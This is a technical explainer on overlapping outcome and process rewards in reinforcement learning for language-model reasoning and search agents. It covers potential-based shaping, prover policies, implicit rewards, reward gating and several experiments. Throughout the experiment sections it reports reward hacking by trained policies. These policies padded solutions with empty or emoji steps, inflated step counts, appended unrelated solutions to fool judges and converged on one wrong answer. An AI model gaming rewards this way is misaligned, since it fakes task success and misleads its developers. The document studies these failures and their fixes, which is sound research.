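Combined into a single number per rollout, these gains are only a second copy of the outcome. An exact copy affects training only if the sum contains other rewards. For example, a format reward would have half the weight relative to correctness that the formula suggests.

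Many algorithms credit each step separately with all the rewards from that step onwards. Step $h$ then receives $R + (R - p_{h-1})$, which is 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5 for the three steps. The outcome still counts twice, because $p_{h-1}$ depends only on what the policy wrote before step $h$ and so acts as a baseline.

In practice, a trained PRM only estimates the chance of success, so it may give a correct final solution 0.9 instead of 1. The gains then add up to the final estimate minus the initial one, and they repeat the outcome reward only to the extent that the final estimate predicts the outcome.

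Rewarding each step with the chance of success itself, instead of the change in that chance, causes a different problem, because steps that make no progress still add to the total. The three steps would total 0.6 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.1. If the policy restated the problem after the first step, the chance would stay at 0.6 and the total would rise to 2.7. A rollout that spent ten steps at a chance of 0.5 and then failed would total 5. Rewarding the change would give zero for a step that leaves the chance the same. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong model's chances of success as rewards, the trained policies only rephrased the question.

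### Potential-based shaping

The general rule behind paying for differences comes from Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who published it in 1999. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Their method assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state $s$. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the steps so far. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

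$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If later rewards count as much as immediate ones (discount factor $\gamma = 1$), the extra rewards of a rollout telescope to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential is also zero whenever a rollout ends, every rollout for the prompt gains the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best.

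The rollout above follows this rule except at the end, where its potential is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the rule, the last step's extra reward would be 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The extra rewards would then add up to −0.4 for every rollout, correct or not, and the total would be $R - 0.4$, which counts the outcome once.

If the potential at the final state equals the outcome reward $R$, the best policy is unchanged when correctness is the only goal, because maximising $2R$ also maximises $R$. This is no longer guaranteed once another reward is added. A policy that maximises $2R$ plus a format reward may sacrifice some format for correctness where a policy that maximises $R$ plus the same format reward would not. Whether rewarding differences in the chance of success causes double counting therefore depends on the value the designer gives to the final state.

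### Progress measured with another policy

Setlur and colleagues found a closely related overlap when a process reward measures the policy's own progress. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be policy $\pi$'s chance of reaching a correct answer after taking step $a$ in state $s$, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the average of this chance over steps sampled from the policy. The step's advantage is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. With outcome rewards alone, the policy gradient multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ by $Q^\pi(s,a)$ on average.

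If the designer adds the policy's own advantage as a process reward with weight $\alpha$, the multiplier becomes

$$Q^\pi + \alpha A^\pi = (1+\alpha)\,A^\pi + V^\pi$$

Since $V^\pi$ does not depend on the chosen step, it cancels from the expected update like any other baseline. The same is true of the $V^\pi$ inside $Q^\pi$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q^\pi + \alpha A^\pi)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

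The update points in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone and is $1+\alpha$ times as long. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two steps, one with a 0.6 chance of success and the other with a 0.2 chance. Their advantages are 0.2 and −0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the multipliers are 0.7 and 0.1, so the gap between the steps grows from 0.4 to 0.6, a factor of 1.5. If the sum includes no other rewards, this has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

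The result holds for the average over many rollouts. In a single rollout the outcome is 0 or 1, which is a much noisier signal than a good estimate of the advantage. A process reward based on such an estimate could therefore speed up learning, even though it adds no new goal and no new preference between steps.

To get a different signal, Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second policy $\mu$, called the prover. The process reward for a step is $A^\mu$, the change in the prover's chance of success. A very strong prover is of little use because it can solve the problem after almost any step, even one that only repeats the question, so its chance of success hardly changes. A very weak prover is also of little use, because it fails after almost any step. They proved that, in an idealised setting, the policy's guaranteed improvement grows with the variation in $A^\mu$ between its possible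 steps and shrinks when $A^\mu$ and $A^\pi$ disagree strongly.

A useful prover therefore overlaps with the policy to some degree. We can split its advantage into the part that the policy's own advantage predicts and a remainder, $A^\mu = bA^\pi + e$. The combined signal, apart from the baseline, is then

$$A^\pi + \alpha A^\mu = (1+\alpha b)\,A^\pi + \alpha e$$

The first term contains the double count, and only $e$ can change the relative merits of two steps.

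One suggested prover, best-of-$K$, shows how much can depend on the size of the reward instead of its content. It samples $K$ solutions from the policy and picks the best. With a perfect checker, its chance of success is $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$. If the policy has a 5 per cent chance of success from one step and 15 per cent from another, a best-of-4 prover has chances of 19 and 48 per cent, so the gap grows from 10 to 29 percentage points. With $K = 100$, both chances are above 99 per cent and the gap almost disappears. The formula rises with $Q^\pi$, so the prover always ranks steps in the same order as the policy's own chances. It mainly gives more weight to steps from which the policy rarely succeeds, so it repeats the outcome signal where that signal is weakest.

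Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy task in which a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of symbols. With a suitable prover, the policy needed about a tenth as many samples as with outcome rewards alone. Provers that were too weak or too strong did not help.

They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Both had already learned from example solutions and from their own correct answers. The researchers compared training on outcome rewards alone with training that added the estimated progress of a fixed prover. Adding this reward raised both models' test accuracy by more than 7 per cent, and training reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. The prover with 2 billion parameters worked best for both models. When the researchers sampled many answers per problem, the policy trained with progress rewards was also more likely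 to produce at least one correct answer.

These were among the first large gains from dense rewards in this kind of training, since earlier automated PRMs had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2 per cent. The comparison does not separate the effect of the new information in $e$ from the effects of the larger weight on the outcome and the lower noise. Later developers also wanted to avoid the computation that sampling requires. In 2025, Cui, Yuan and colleagues wrote in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that the leading models still depended mainly on outcome rewards, that sampling-based step rewards require about ten times as many rollouts, and that a policy eventually learns to exploit a fixed reward model. They instead used a process reward that they could update during training from outcome labels alone.

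### Process rewards learned from outcomes

Yuan and colleagues had introduced this kind of reward, which they call an implicit process reward. Its basis is a pair of language models, a trained one $\pi_\phi$ and a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for token $y_t$ is a log-ratio, which is positive if the trained model finds the token more likely than the reference does:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

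Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ are the earlier tokens of the response, and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The sum of these rewards over the response, $R_\phi(y)$, is the learned outcome reward. A logistic function turns this sum into a probability that the response is correct. For example, a sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that these probabilities match the actual outcomes. The training data contain no judgements of individual steps.

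Yuan and colleagues proved that the sum of the rewards over the first $t$ tokens is a kind of forecast of the final sum: an average of $R_\phi$ over the reference model's possible completions, with extra weight on high-scoring ones. Each token's reward is the change in this forecast. Implicit process rewards therefore telescope by construction, and their running sum starts at 0 and ends at $R_\phi(y)$. When the team added step labels obtained by sampling completions, the model did not improve further, which fits the idea that such labels carry largely the same information, since they also derive from outcomes.

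Cui and colleagues used these rewards in a method called PRIME. For each prompt, PRIME samples several rollouts, scores the outcomes, and calculates separate returns for the outcome rewards and the token rewards before adding them. With no discounting, the advantage of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens is

$$A_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \big(r_\phi(y_s) - b_\phi\big) + \big(r_o(y) - b_o\big)$$

Here $r_o$ is the real outcome reward, $b_o$ is its average over the other rollouts for the prompt, and $b_\phi$ is the average token reward in those rollouts. Since the token rewards from $t$ onwards equal the full sum minus the earlier part, we can rewrite the advantage as

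$$A_t = R_\phi(y) - \sum_{s<t} r_\phi(y_s) - (T-t+1)\,b_\phi + r_o(y) - b_o$$

The first token has no earlier tokens whose share must be subtracted, so its advantage contains the whole learned outcome $R_\phi(y)$ and the whole real outcome $r_o(y)$. At a later token, the process term contains only the part of the learned outcome that remains after subtracting the earlier tokens' share. If the full sum is 2 and the earlier tokens account for 1.5, the process term is 0.5 before the baseline, while the outcome term is the same as at the first token.

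This smaller number does not mean that the double count fades towards the end of the response. Suppose two continuations of equal length start from the same point, and one leads to a correct answer with $R_\phi = 2$ while the other leads to a wrong answer with $R_\phi = -2$. Their process terms are 0.5 and −3.5. The difference is 4, just as at the first token, because the earlier part is the same for both and cancels. The outcome term adds a difference of 1 at every token. Because $R_\phi$ can go well beyond the range from 0 to 1, the learned copy can have more influence than the outcome reward it copies.

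The baseline $b_\phi$ also makes the advantage depend on length. PRIME subtracts it once for every remaining token, so when the average token reward is positive, a longer continuation lowers the advantage more. With $b_\phi = 0.002$, an extra 500 tokens would lower the advantage by 1, as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer in the outcome term. The effect reverses if the average is negative.

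Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Compared with training on outcome rewards alone, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient and improved performance on hard mathematics problems by 6.9 per cent. Because PRIME both adds detailed credit and increases the influence of the outcome, these figures cannot show how much each change contributed.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that outcome labels constrain only the sum of the token rewards, not how it is divided among the tokens. If a two-step solution should receive a total of 2, a model that gives both points to the first step fits the label as well as one that gives both to the second. The labels therefore directly determine only the total, which duplicates the outcome. The division among tokens could add information, but it may instead reflect formatting or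 other accidental patterns.

To fix this, they train the model to predict the eventual outcome after every token and use the differences between these predictions as rewards. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model locates errors in a solution, rose from 25.4 to 39.1. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with the new reward reached an average accuracy of 16.3 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for one trained with an implicit reward learned from pairs of better and worse responses. The labels are still outcomes, so the method improves how reward is divided among steps but adds no information separate from the outcome.

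### Information gain in search agents

Developers have another way to estimate progress when they train agents that answer questions by searching. They know the correct answer during training, so they can measure how much each search changes the probability that the language model produces it. This change is the turn's information gain. *A2TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier method, IGPO, uses it as a reward. If $p_t$ is the probability the policy gives to the correct answer after turn $t$ (the geometric mean of its token probabilities), the gain is $p_t - p_{t-1}$. Each search turn receives its gain, and the last turn, in which the agent answers, receives the outcome reward $R$.

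IGPO normalises all these rewards together and credits each turn with the sum of its own and later rewards. Without discounting, turn $t$ of a rollout with $T$ turns has the advantage

$$A_t = \frac{p_{T-1} - p_{t-1} + R - (T-t+1)\,m}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards for the prompt. For the answering turn, the gains cancel and the outcome counts once. For a search turn, the formula contains both $R$ and $p_{T-1}$, the probability of the correct answer just before the agent responds. If the answer were a single token and the agent gave it immediately, $p_{T-1}$ would equal the chance of earning $R$. Search turns therefore receive both the outcome and a forecast of it. As in PRIME, subtracting the mean once per remaining turn makes the result depend on length.

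Chen and colleagues normalise each gain only against the gains of other rollouts at the same turn, then add up the later gains and divide by the square root of their number. They then add the normalised outcome to every turn. The gains no longer telescope exactly, because each turn has its own mean and standard deviation. However, a rollout that gathers strong evidence will still tend to have both high gains and a correct answer. The method improved on earlier reinforcement-learning methods by about 1.7 points on average over seven question-answering benchmarks, but this comparison reflects the combined changes to normalisation, summing and the size of permitted updates.

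Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure the probability of the correct answer with a frozen copy of the initial policy. In the terms of Setlur and colleagues, this copy resembles a fixed prover. The value of a state depends on how far the model still is from finding the answer certain. With $d_k$ as this distance after $k$ searches, measured in log-probability plus a small constant, the gain of the next search is

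$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A search that halves the distance earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and a redundant search earns 0. The gains telescope, so an agent cannot increase their sum by adding useless searches. TRACE then averages each gain with those of the next few turns, because a search may help only when the agent opens one of the results. The averaged gains no longer telescope exactly.

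The outcome enters the formula for some turns twice in plain sight. If $A^{\text{out}}$ is the normalised outcome advantage and $c_k$ the averaged gain, the advantage of one of the last turns before the answer is

$$\alpha_{\text{out}} A^{\text{out}} + \alpha_{\text{turn}}\big(c_k + \lambda\,\gamma^{\,T-k} A^{\text{out}}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of searches, and $k$ indexes them from 0 to $T-1$. If all the weights were 1 and the discount $\gamma$ were 0.9, the outcome would have a coefficient of 1.9 at the last search. Tao and colleagues added the second outcome term to tie late turns to the final result, so this extra weight is deliberate, unlike the further overlap between $c_k$ and the outcome.

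| Method | How the outcome affects search turns | How it affects the answering turn |
|---|---|---|
| IGPO | Directly, and through later gains | Directly |
| A2TGPO | Directly, and through rescaled later gains | Directly |
| TRACE | Directly, through averaged gains, and through an extra term in the last turns | Directly |

*CIGPO* (2026) trains agents to read evidence over several turns and reports figures on the size of this overlap. Total information gain averaged 4.06 over 1,811 rollouts with correct answers, 3.28 over 390 with partly correct answers, and 2.10 over 1,251 with wrong answers in a valid format. Another 520 rollouts broke the format rules and earned no outcome credit, but their gain still averaged 2.97.

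The gain therefore rises with correctness but doesn't match it exactly. Wrong rollouts earned about half as much as correct ones, and many agents apparently found useful evidence but failed to present an answer properly. The averages combine many questions and stages of training, and *CIGPO* notes that easy questions could produce both high gains and correct answers. The relation may therefore be weaker within a single question.

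### Rewards that depend on a correct answer

A designer can also create a correlation between rewards that measure unrelated things. Gating pays one reward only if another passes a threshold, and designers often use it so that the policy cannot collect points for good style with a wrong answer. Suppose correctness $a$ is 0 or 1, and a format reward $f$ is 1 only if the answer is both correct and well formatted. Let $p_a$ and $p_f$ be the shares of rollouts that earn each reward. Every rollout with $f = 1$ also has $a = 1$, so the average of the product $af$ is simply $p_f$. The covariance is then

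$$\operatorname{Cov}(a,f) = p_f - p_a p_f = p_f(1-p_a)$$

Dividing by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)}$ and $\sqrt{p_f(1-p_f)}$, gives the formula that Olaleye and colleagues derive:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{p_f\,(1-p_a)}{p_a\,(1-p_f)}}$$

If 60 per cent of the rollouts are correct and 50 per cent are both correct and well formatted, the correlation between correctness and the gated format reward is 0.82. Five out of six correct answers then have the right format. If the same share of wrong answers also had it, format and correctness would be unrelated before gating, and the gate alone would raise the correlation from 0 to 0.82.

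The gate's effect changes as the policy improves. Throughout the next table, five in six correct answers have the right format.

| Share of correct answers | Share earning the gated reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.88 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.58 |

When most answers are wrong, both rewards are usually zero together, which produces most of the correlation. When most are right, correctness hardly varies, and differences in format account for more of the variation in the gated reward. But if the policy also learns the format perfectly, $p_f$ equals $p_a$, so the format reward is identical to the correctness reward and the correlation is 1. Olaleye and colleagues found this in a mathematics run with GDPO, where the correlation was about 0.96 at step 10 and 1 at steps 50 and 500.

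Gating also makes secondary rewards correlate with each other. Suppose 60 per cent of all answers are correct, and two unrelated criteria are each met by five in six correct answers. After gating, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.67, because both are zero for every wrong answer. Olaleye and colleagues gated rewards in this way in their tool-calling experiments.

To find the effect on the weights, we can split the gated reward as before. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on format, and with five in six correct answers well formatted,

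$$a + 0.5f = 1.42a + 0.5\left(f - \tfrac{5}{6}a\right)$$

A correct answer is therefore worth 1.42 on average instead of 1. This is what the designer wanted if the half point was meant as a bonus for well-formatted correct answers, but not if correctness was meant to count only twice as much as format. The formula also applies without an explicit gate whenever one achievement requires another. For example, a program must run before it can pass its tests.

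### What a process reward can add

Outcome and process rewards both reflect whether the rollout succeeds, but a process reward can also show which steps helped. In a failed rollout with three steps, the chance of success might go from 0.4 to 0.8, then to 0.7 and finally to 0. Training on the outcome makes all three steps less likely. Rewarding each step for the change in the chance of success gives 0.4, −0.1 and −0.7, which reinforces the first step and discourages the last one most.

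This information disappears if the training program adds the gains into one score for the rollout, since their sum is always −0.4. It is also harder to see when each step receives its own gain plus all later ones, because the first step then gets −0.4 even though it doubled the chance of success. To preserve the local information, the program needs to credit each step with only its own gain or a short window of gains, as in TRACE.

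When a process reward credits each step for raising the policy's own chance of success, it mainly reduces the number of rollouts needed for training. Averaged over enough rollouts, the outcome reward would favour the same steps, because good early steps lead to success more often. If the chance of success is instead that of another policy, called the prover, the process reward can also favour steps that the current policy can't yet turn into success. Setlur and colleagues attribute much of their improvement to this, since steps that make progress for the prover are rewarded even in failed rollouts.

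A process reward can also detect faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. In the earlier problem about the discounted shirt, a model might write that shops prefer round discounts, assume a discount of 10 euros and arrive at the correct answer of 50. A reward based on the chance of success does not detect this error, because the unfounded assumption raises that chance and is therefore rewarded. Implicit rewards and information gain have the same limitation, since they also reward whatever leads to the correct answer.

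The process reward can penalise the assumption only if it uses evidence other than the outcome, such as step labels written by people or a grader that checks whether each line follows from the previous ones. Such a reward varies among correct answers, which all receive the same outcome reward when that reward is 0 or 1.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the correctness of each step should have. Setlur and colleagues argue that process rewards should help the policy reach correct answers and need not mainly judge whether each step is correct, because it may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps while it explores. Cui and colleagues warn that outcome rewards can encourage correct answers with incorrect reasoning, but also note that a wrong step may help by ruling out an approach. A strict grader would penalise that step as well as the unfounded guess about the discount.

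## What goes wrong in training when the rewards overlap?

In experiments, adding a reward that overlaps with the outcome reward has had effects ranging from no change to a collapse in accuracy, but the overlap did not cause the worst collapses.

### When only the size of the update changes

When correctness is the only reward, adding an exact copy of it doubles the total reward. GRPO's advantages don't change, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also doubles. If a method only subtracts the mean, its gradient doubles.

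The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, can cancel this factor too. The widely used optimiser Adam changes each parameter by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If all gradients double, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both double, so the parameter changes by almost the same amount. Adam would likewise largely cancel the larger update from rewarding a policy for its own progress.

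Adam can cancel the factor only if it is the same for all prompts and changes slowly. If two rewards agree on only some prompts, those prompts gain influence within the batch, and Adam cannot undo this because it receives only the combined gradient. Group normalisation can undo it because it works on each prompt separately.

The effect of double counting also depends on where the penalty for drifting from the reference model is applied. In GRPO the penalty is separate from the reward, so duplicating the correctness reward doesn't change the penalty's relative weight if the advantages stay the same. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates its baseline with a second trained model, usually includes the penalty in the reward. Doubling the correctness reward then halves the penalty's relative weight, and neither normalisation nor Adam restores it.

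### A learned copy of the outcome

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested adding an imperfect copy of the reward for correct answers. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with known answers. One version received a reward only for a correct answer. Another also received the score of an outcome reward model they had trained to predict whether a solution was correct. The weights were 5 for the correct-answer reward, 1 for the learned score and 0.1 for the drift penalty.

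When the model always chose its most likely next token, its accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 24.90 per cent before training to 30.58 per cent with the correctness reward alone and 30.57 per cent with both rewards. With randomly sampled answers, the two trained versions scored 27.05 and 27.12 per cent. The length of their solutions also changed similarly. Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest that the learned score adds no information when the program can check the answer itself.

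This result fits the calculation for an exact copy, but it is a weak test of whether double counting is harmful. Even an exact copy would have raised the value of a correct answer only from 5 to 6 and cut the relative weight of the drift penalty by a sixth. The total reward also included nothing for format or clarity that the extra weight on correctness could have outweighed.

### Exploiting the part that is not shared

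The same experiment went badly wrong when the researchers replaced the outcome reward model with a PRM. They had labelled a step as correct if at least one of eight completions from it reached the right answer, so the PRM's training labels also came from outcomes. During training, the policy received the PRM's score after every step, and the scores added up.

After one pass through the training data, accuracy fell to 11.16 per cent, less than half its value before training. The policy had learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. In one solution, vague steps such as "Establish formula" scored above 0.9. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored 0.1 to 0.2, but each added to the total, which reached 146.42. At 0.13 per step, 39 empty steps earn more than the 5 points for a correct answer.

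The total grew with the number of steps, as in the earlier example where each step's reward was its chance of success. The number of steps was unrelated to correctness, so the policy exploited a part of the process reward that was absent from the outcome reward. Even a process reward uncorrelated with the outcome would create the same incentive to add steps if it were positive for every step.

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $s_k$ and sets any positive result to zero:

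$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Good steps then earn nothing and poor ones cost something. Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. In a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & k < K-1\\ s_k & k = K-1\\ 0 & k = K\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no process reward because the outcome reward already covers it. The table shows both corrections applied to a four-step solution, with a threshold of 0.8 for Clip.

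| Step | PRM score | Clip | Delta | Delta, this step and all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy repeated the first step ten times and each copy scored 0.9, the plain sum would rise by 9, but the total under Clip and Delta would not rise. An empty step with a score of 0.13 would lower the total by 0.67 under Clip.

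The last column shows that Delta credits every step except the last with its own score. Adding the outcome reward $R$ gives each of these steps $R + \alpha s_k$, where $\alpha$ weights the process reward relative to the outcome. Since $s_k$ estimates whether the solution can still succeed, it overlaps with $R$. Delta keeps this overlap and removes only the gain from adding steps.

| Rewards | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, sampled answers |
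|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With normalised PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| With normalised PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Rows that don't list a number of epochs give results for the final model, after five epochs. Normalising the PRM scores only delayed the collapse. Delta prevented it even though the overlap remained, which is good evidence that the overlap didn't cause the collapse.

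The researchers also trained five other Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, adding the process reward with both corrections changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and 0.9 percentage points when the models chose their most likely tokens. With sampled answers, it raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The corrected process reward therefore gave a small gain over the outcome reward alone, perhaps because it credited individual steps.

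### Blending verdicts on steps with a verdict on the answer

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found another way for a policy to exploit the number of steps. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge mathematics solutions. It writes a reason and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. The final verdict depends partly on the step verdicts because the model writes it after them, so the two overlap.

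They then used this judge to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, taking 16 rollouts for each of 17,000 problems. One reward used only the final verdict. Another combined it with the share of steps that the judge marked correct:

$$r = 0.6\,y + 0.4\,\frac{k}{n}$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the final verdict is positive and 0 otherwise, and $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct.

Two other variants normalised the final verdict first and used the step verdicts afterwards. Global Step-Reward adds 80 per cent of the final verdict's advantage to 20 per cent of an advantage calculated from the steps. Selective Advantage keeps the final verdict's advantage for correct steps when that advantage is positive and for incorrect steps when it is negative, and sets it to zero for all other steps. If a rollout with an advantage of 0.9 has one wrong step, the correct steps keep 0.9 and the wrong one gets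 0.

| Reward | Use of the step verdicts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the known answer | None | 38% |
| Final verdict only | None | 41.13% |
| 60% final verdict, 40% share of correct steps | Added to the reward | Lowest of the four rewards from the judge |
| Global Step-Reward | Added to the advantage | 41.19% |
| Selective Advantage | Keep or cancel the advantage | 44.0% |

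The averages cover MATH-500 and the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. Rahman and colleagues attribute the blend's poor result to step inflation. A solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, because the policy had split simple arithmetic into many small steps. Each easy step raised the share of steps that were correct.

Group normalisation can make this incentive much larger than the 40 per cent weight suggests. Suppose two solutions have the same final verdict and two wrong steps each, but one has 19 steps and the other 39. Their rewards differ by only 0.02, but if they are the only rollouts in the group, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. When all the final verdicts in a group agree, the share of correct steps determines the whole update. The policy can therefore exploit the unshared part most easily on prompts where the outcome does not vary.

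Selective Advantage avoids double counting in the sum because it multiplies the final verdict's advantage by 0 or 1. However, it also led to step inflation unless the researchers penalised extra steps, since the judge found few errors in very long solutions. Global Step-Reward divides each step's reward by the number of steps, so without a penalty the policy instead put its whole solution into a single step.

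These results are evidence against rewarding the share of correct steps, but they don't isolate the effect of the overlap, because the variants also differ in how they credit individual steps and in how they can be exploited. The gap of about three points between Selective Advantage and the final verdict alone is also uncertain. In another table, the final-verdict reward averages 45.1 per cent on the same three tests, above the 44.0 per cent for Selective Advantage here. That table uses one answer per problem, and each AIME has 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer raises the average by 1.1 points.

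### Errors that both rewards share

Overlap does more direct harm when both rewards make the same mistake. Suppose grader $j$ gives the score $s + b + e_j$, where $s$ is the true quality, $b$ is an error common to all graders, and $e_j$ is the grader's own error. If the errors are independent of each other, the average of $n$ graders has an error variance of

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

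Averaging across graders reduces only the second term. If both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 0.2, the total error falls from 0.28 with one grader to 0.22 with five, and adding more graders can't bring it below 0.2. When two such scores are added together as an outcome reward and a process reward, the common error $b$ receives both weights, just as the true quality $s$ does. We can't tell from the correlation between the scores how much of their agreement comes from true quality and how much from the common error.

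Researchers have studied this problem mainly with ensembles, which combine several reward models trained for the same purpose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its judgements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This let them measure over-optimisation, the point in training where a learned reward keeps rising but the true one falls. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a similar set-up in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* to argue that ensembles reduce over-optimisation.

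Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model was trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, and the 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

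To see whether reward models make the same mistakes, the researchers had one model pick the best of 64 summaries and had the others score its choice. With the largest models, the model that picked the summary gave it an average score of 2.88, compared with 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Measured against the models with different pretraining, those with the same pretraining therefore shared about half of the picking model's excess score.

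Ensembles of models with different pretraining also worked better than ensembles of models with the same pretraining. A summary picked by a single reward model beat one from the original policy 85.3 per cent of the time, according to a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3 per cent for an ensemble of five models with the same pretraining and 90 per cent for five with different pretraining.

However, different seeds did not remove every error that the ensemble members shared. When the researchers used the second kind of ensemble in reinforcement learning, the share of assistant answers containing a list rose to about 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long when training rewarded general quality, and shorter and less specific when it rewarded factual accuracy. Averaging the members' scores did not help because all of them favoured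 these changes.

The choice of evaluator can hide such errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they evaluated with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data than with the larger reward model trained on it. Later researchers have tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. According to a review in *UMM-RM* (2025), the members of some ensembles share a base network and differ only in their final layers, but ensembles whose members also have small trainable additions inside the network are more effective against reward hacking.

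*ScalePRM* gives a newer example of reward models with a shared weakness. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained policies without rules for presenting the answer. They compared three judges based on the same Qwen model: one gave only a final verdict, another also gave step verdicts, and the third added reasons. All three gave high rewards to responses that failed to solve the problem and then appended a solution to an unrelated problem. With both judges that gave step verdicts, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Allowing only one answer, with no text after it, prevented this.

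A process reward can also pick up errors from the outcome through its training labels. Rahman and colleagues labelled steps either by showing a verifier the correct final answer or by taking the majority verdict from 16 checks of each step made without the answer. Judges trained on the first kind of label scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 67.5 for the second kind. The researchers explain that a verifier shown the answer tends to accept flawed steps before a correct answer and reject sound steps before a wrong one. Its labels then copy the outcome in the cases where the process reward should differ from it.

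Agreement can be a poor reward for the same reason. In another test, the policy earned a reward when its answer matched the most common answer among its 16 attempts. At first this worked about as well as checking answers against the known solution. After 150 updates, the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and accuracy collapsed.

These experiments show that several graders can have the same exploitable error, but none compares using one judge for both the outcome and process rewards with using an independent judge for each. The risk of a shared error is smaller for mathematics problems with known answers, because a program that checks the answer does not have a judge's bias toward lists or long explanations.

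### The point where more reward stops helping

Correlation between rewards can also affect how far a designer should optimize each one. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They evaluated the results with an average of other measures of wording and diversity, in place of human ratings.

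They first trained the policy on the METEOR reward alone and on the intent reward alone. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing. They call the reward level where the evaluation score peaked the "proxy point". They then fitted a surface to the combined data from these runs to predict the evaluation score from both rewards. The METEOR and intent levels at the surface's highest point differed from the two proxy points found separately.

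A simple model shows how correlation can cause such a difference. Let $x$ and $y$ be the levels of the two rewards, both starting at 0, and let the true quality be

$$2-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2$$

Quality is highest when both rewards, $x$ and $y$, equal 1. If training on $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged, quality peaks at $x=1$. Likewise, if training on $y$ leaves $x$ unchanged, quality peaks at $y=1$. But if $y$ is always $2x$, training on either reward leads to a peak at $x=0.6$ and $y=1.2$. A designer who used 0.6 and 1.2 as targets would stop too early on $x$ and too late on $y$.

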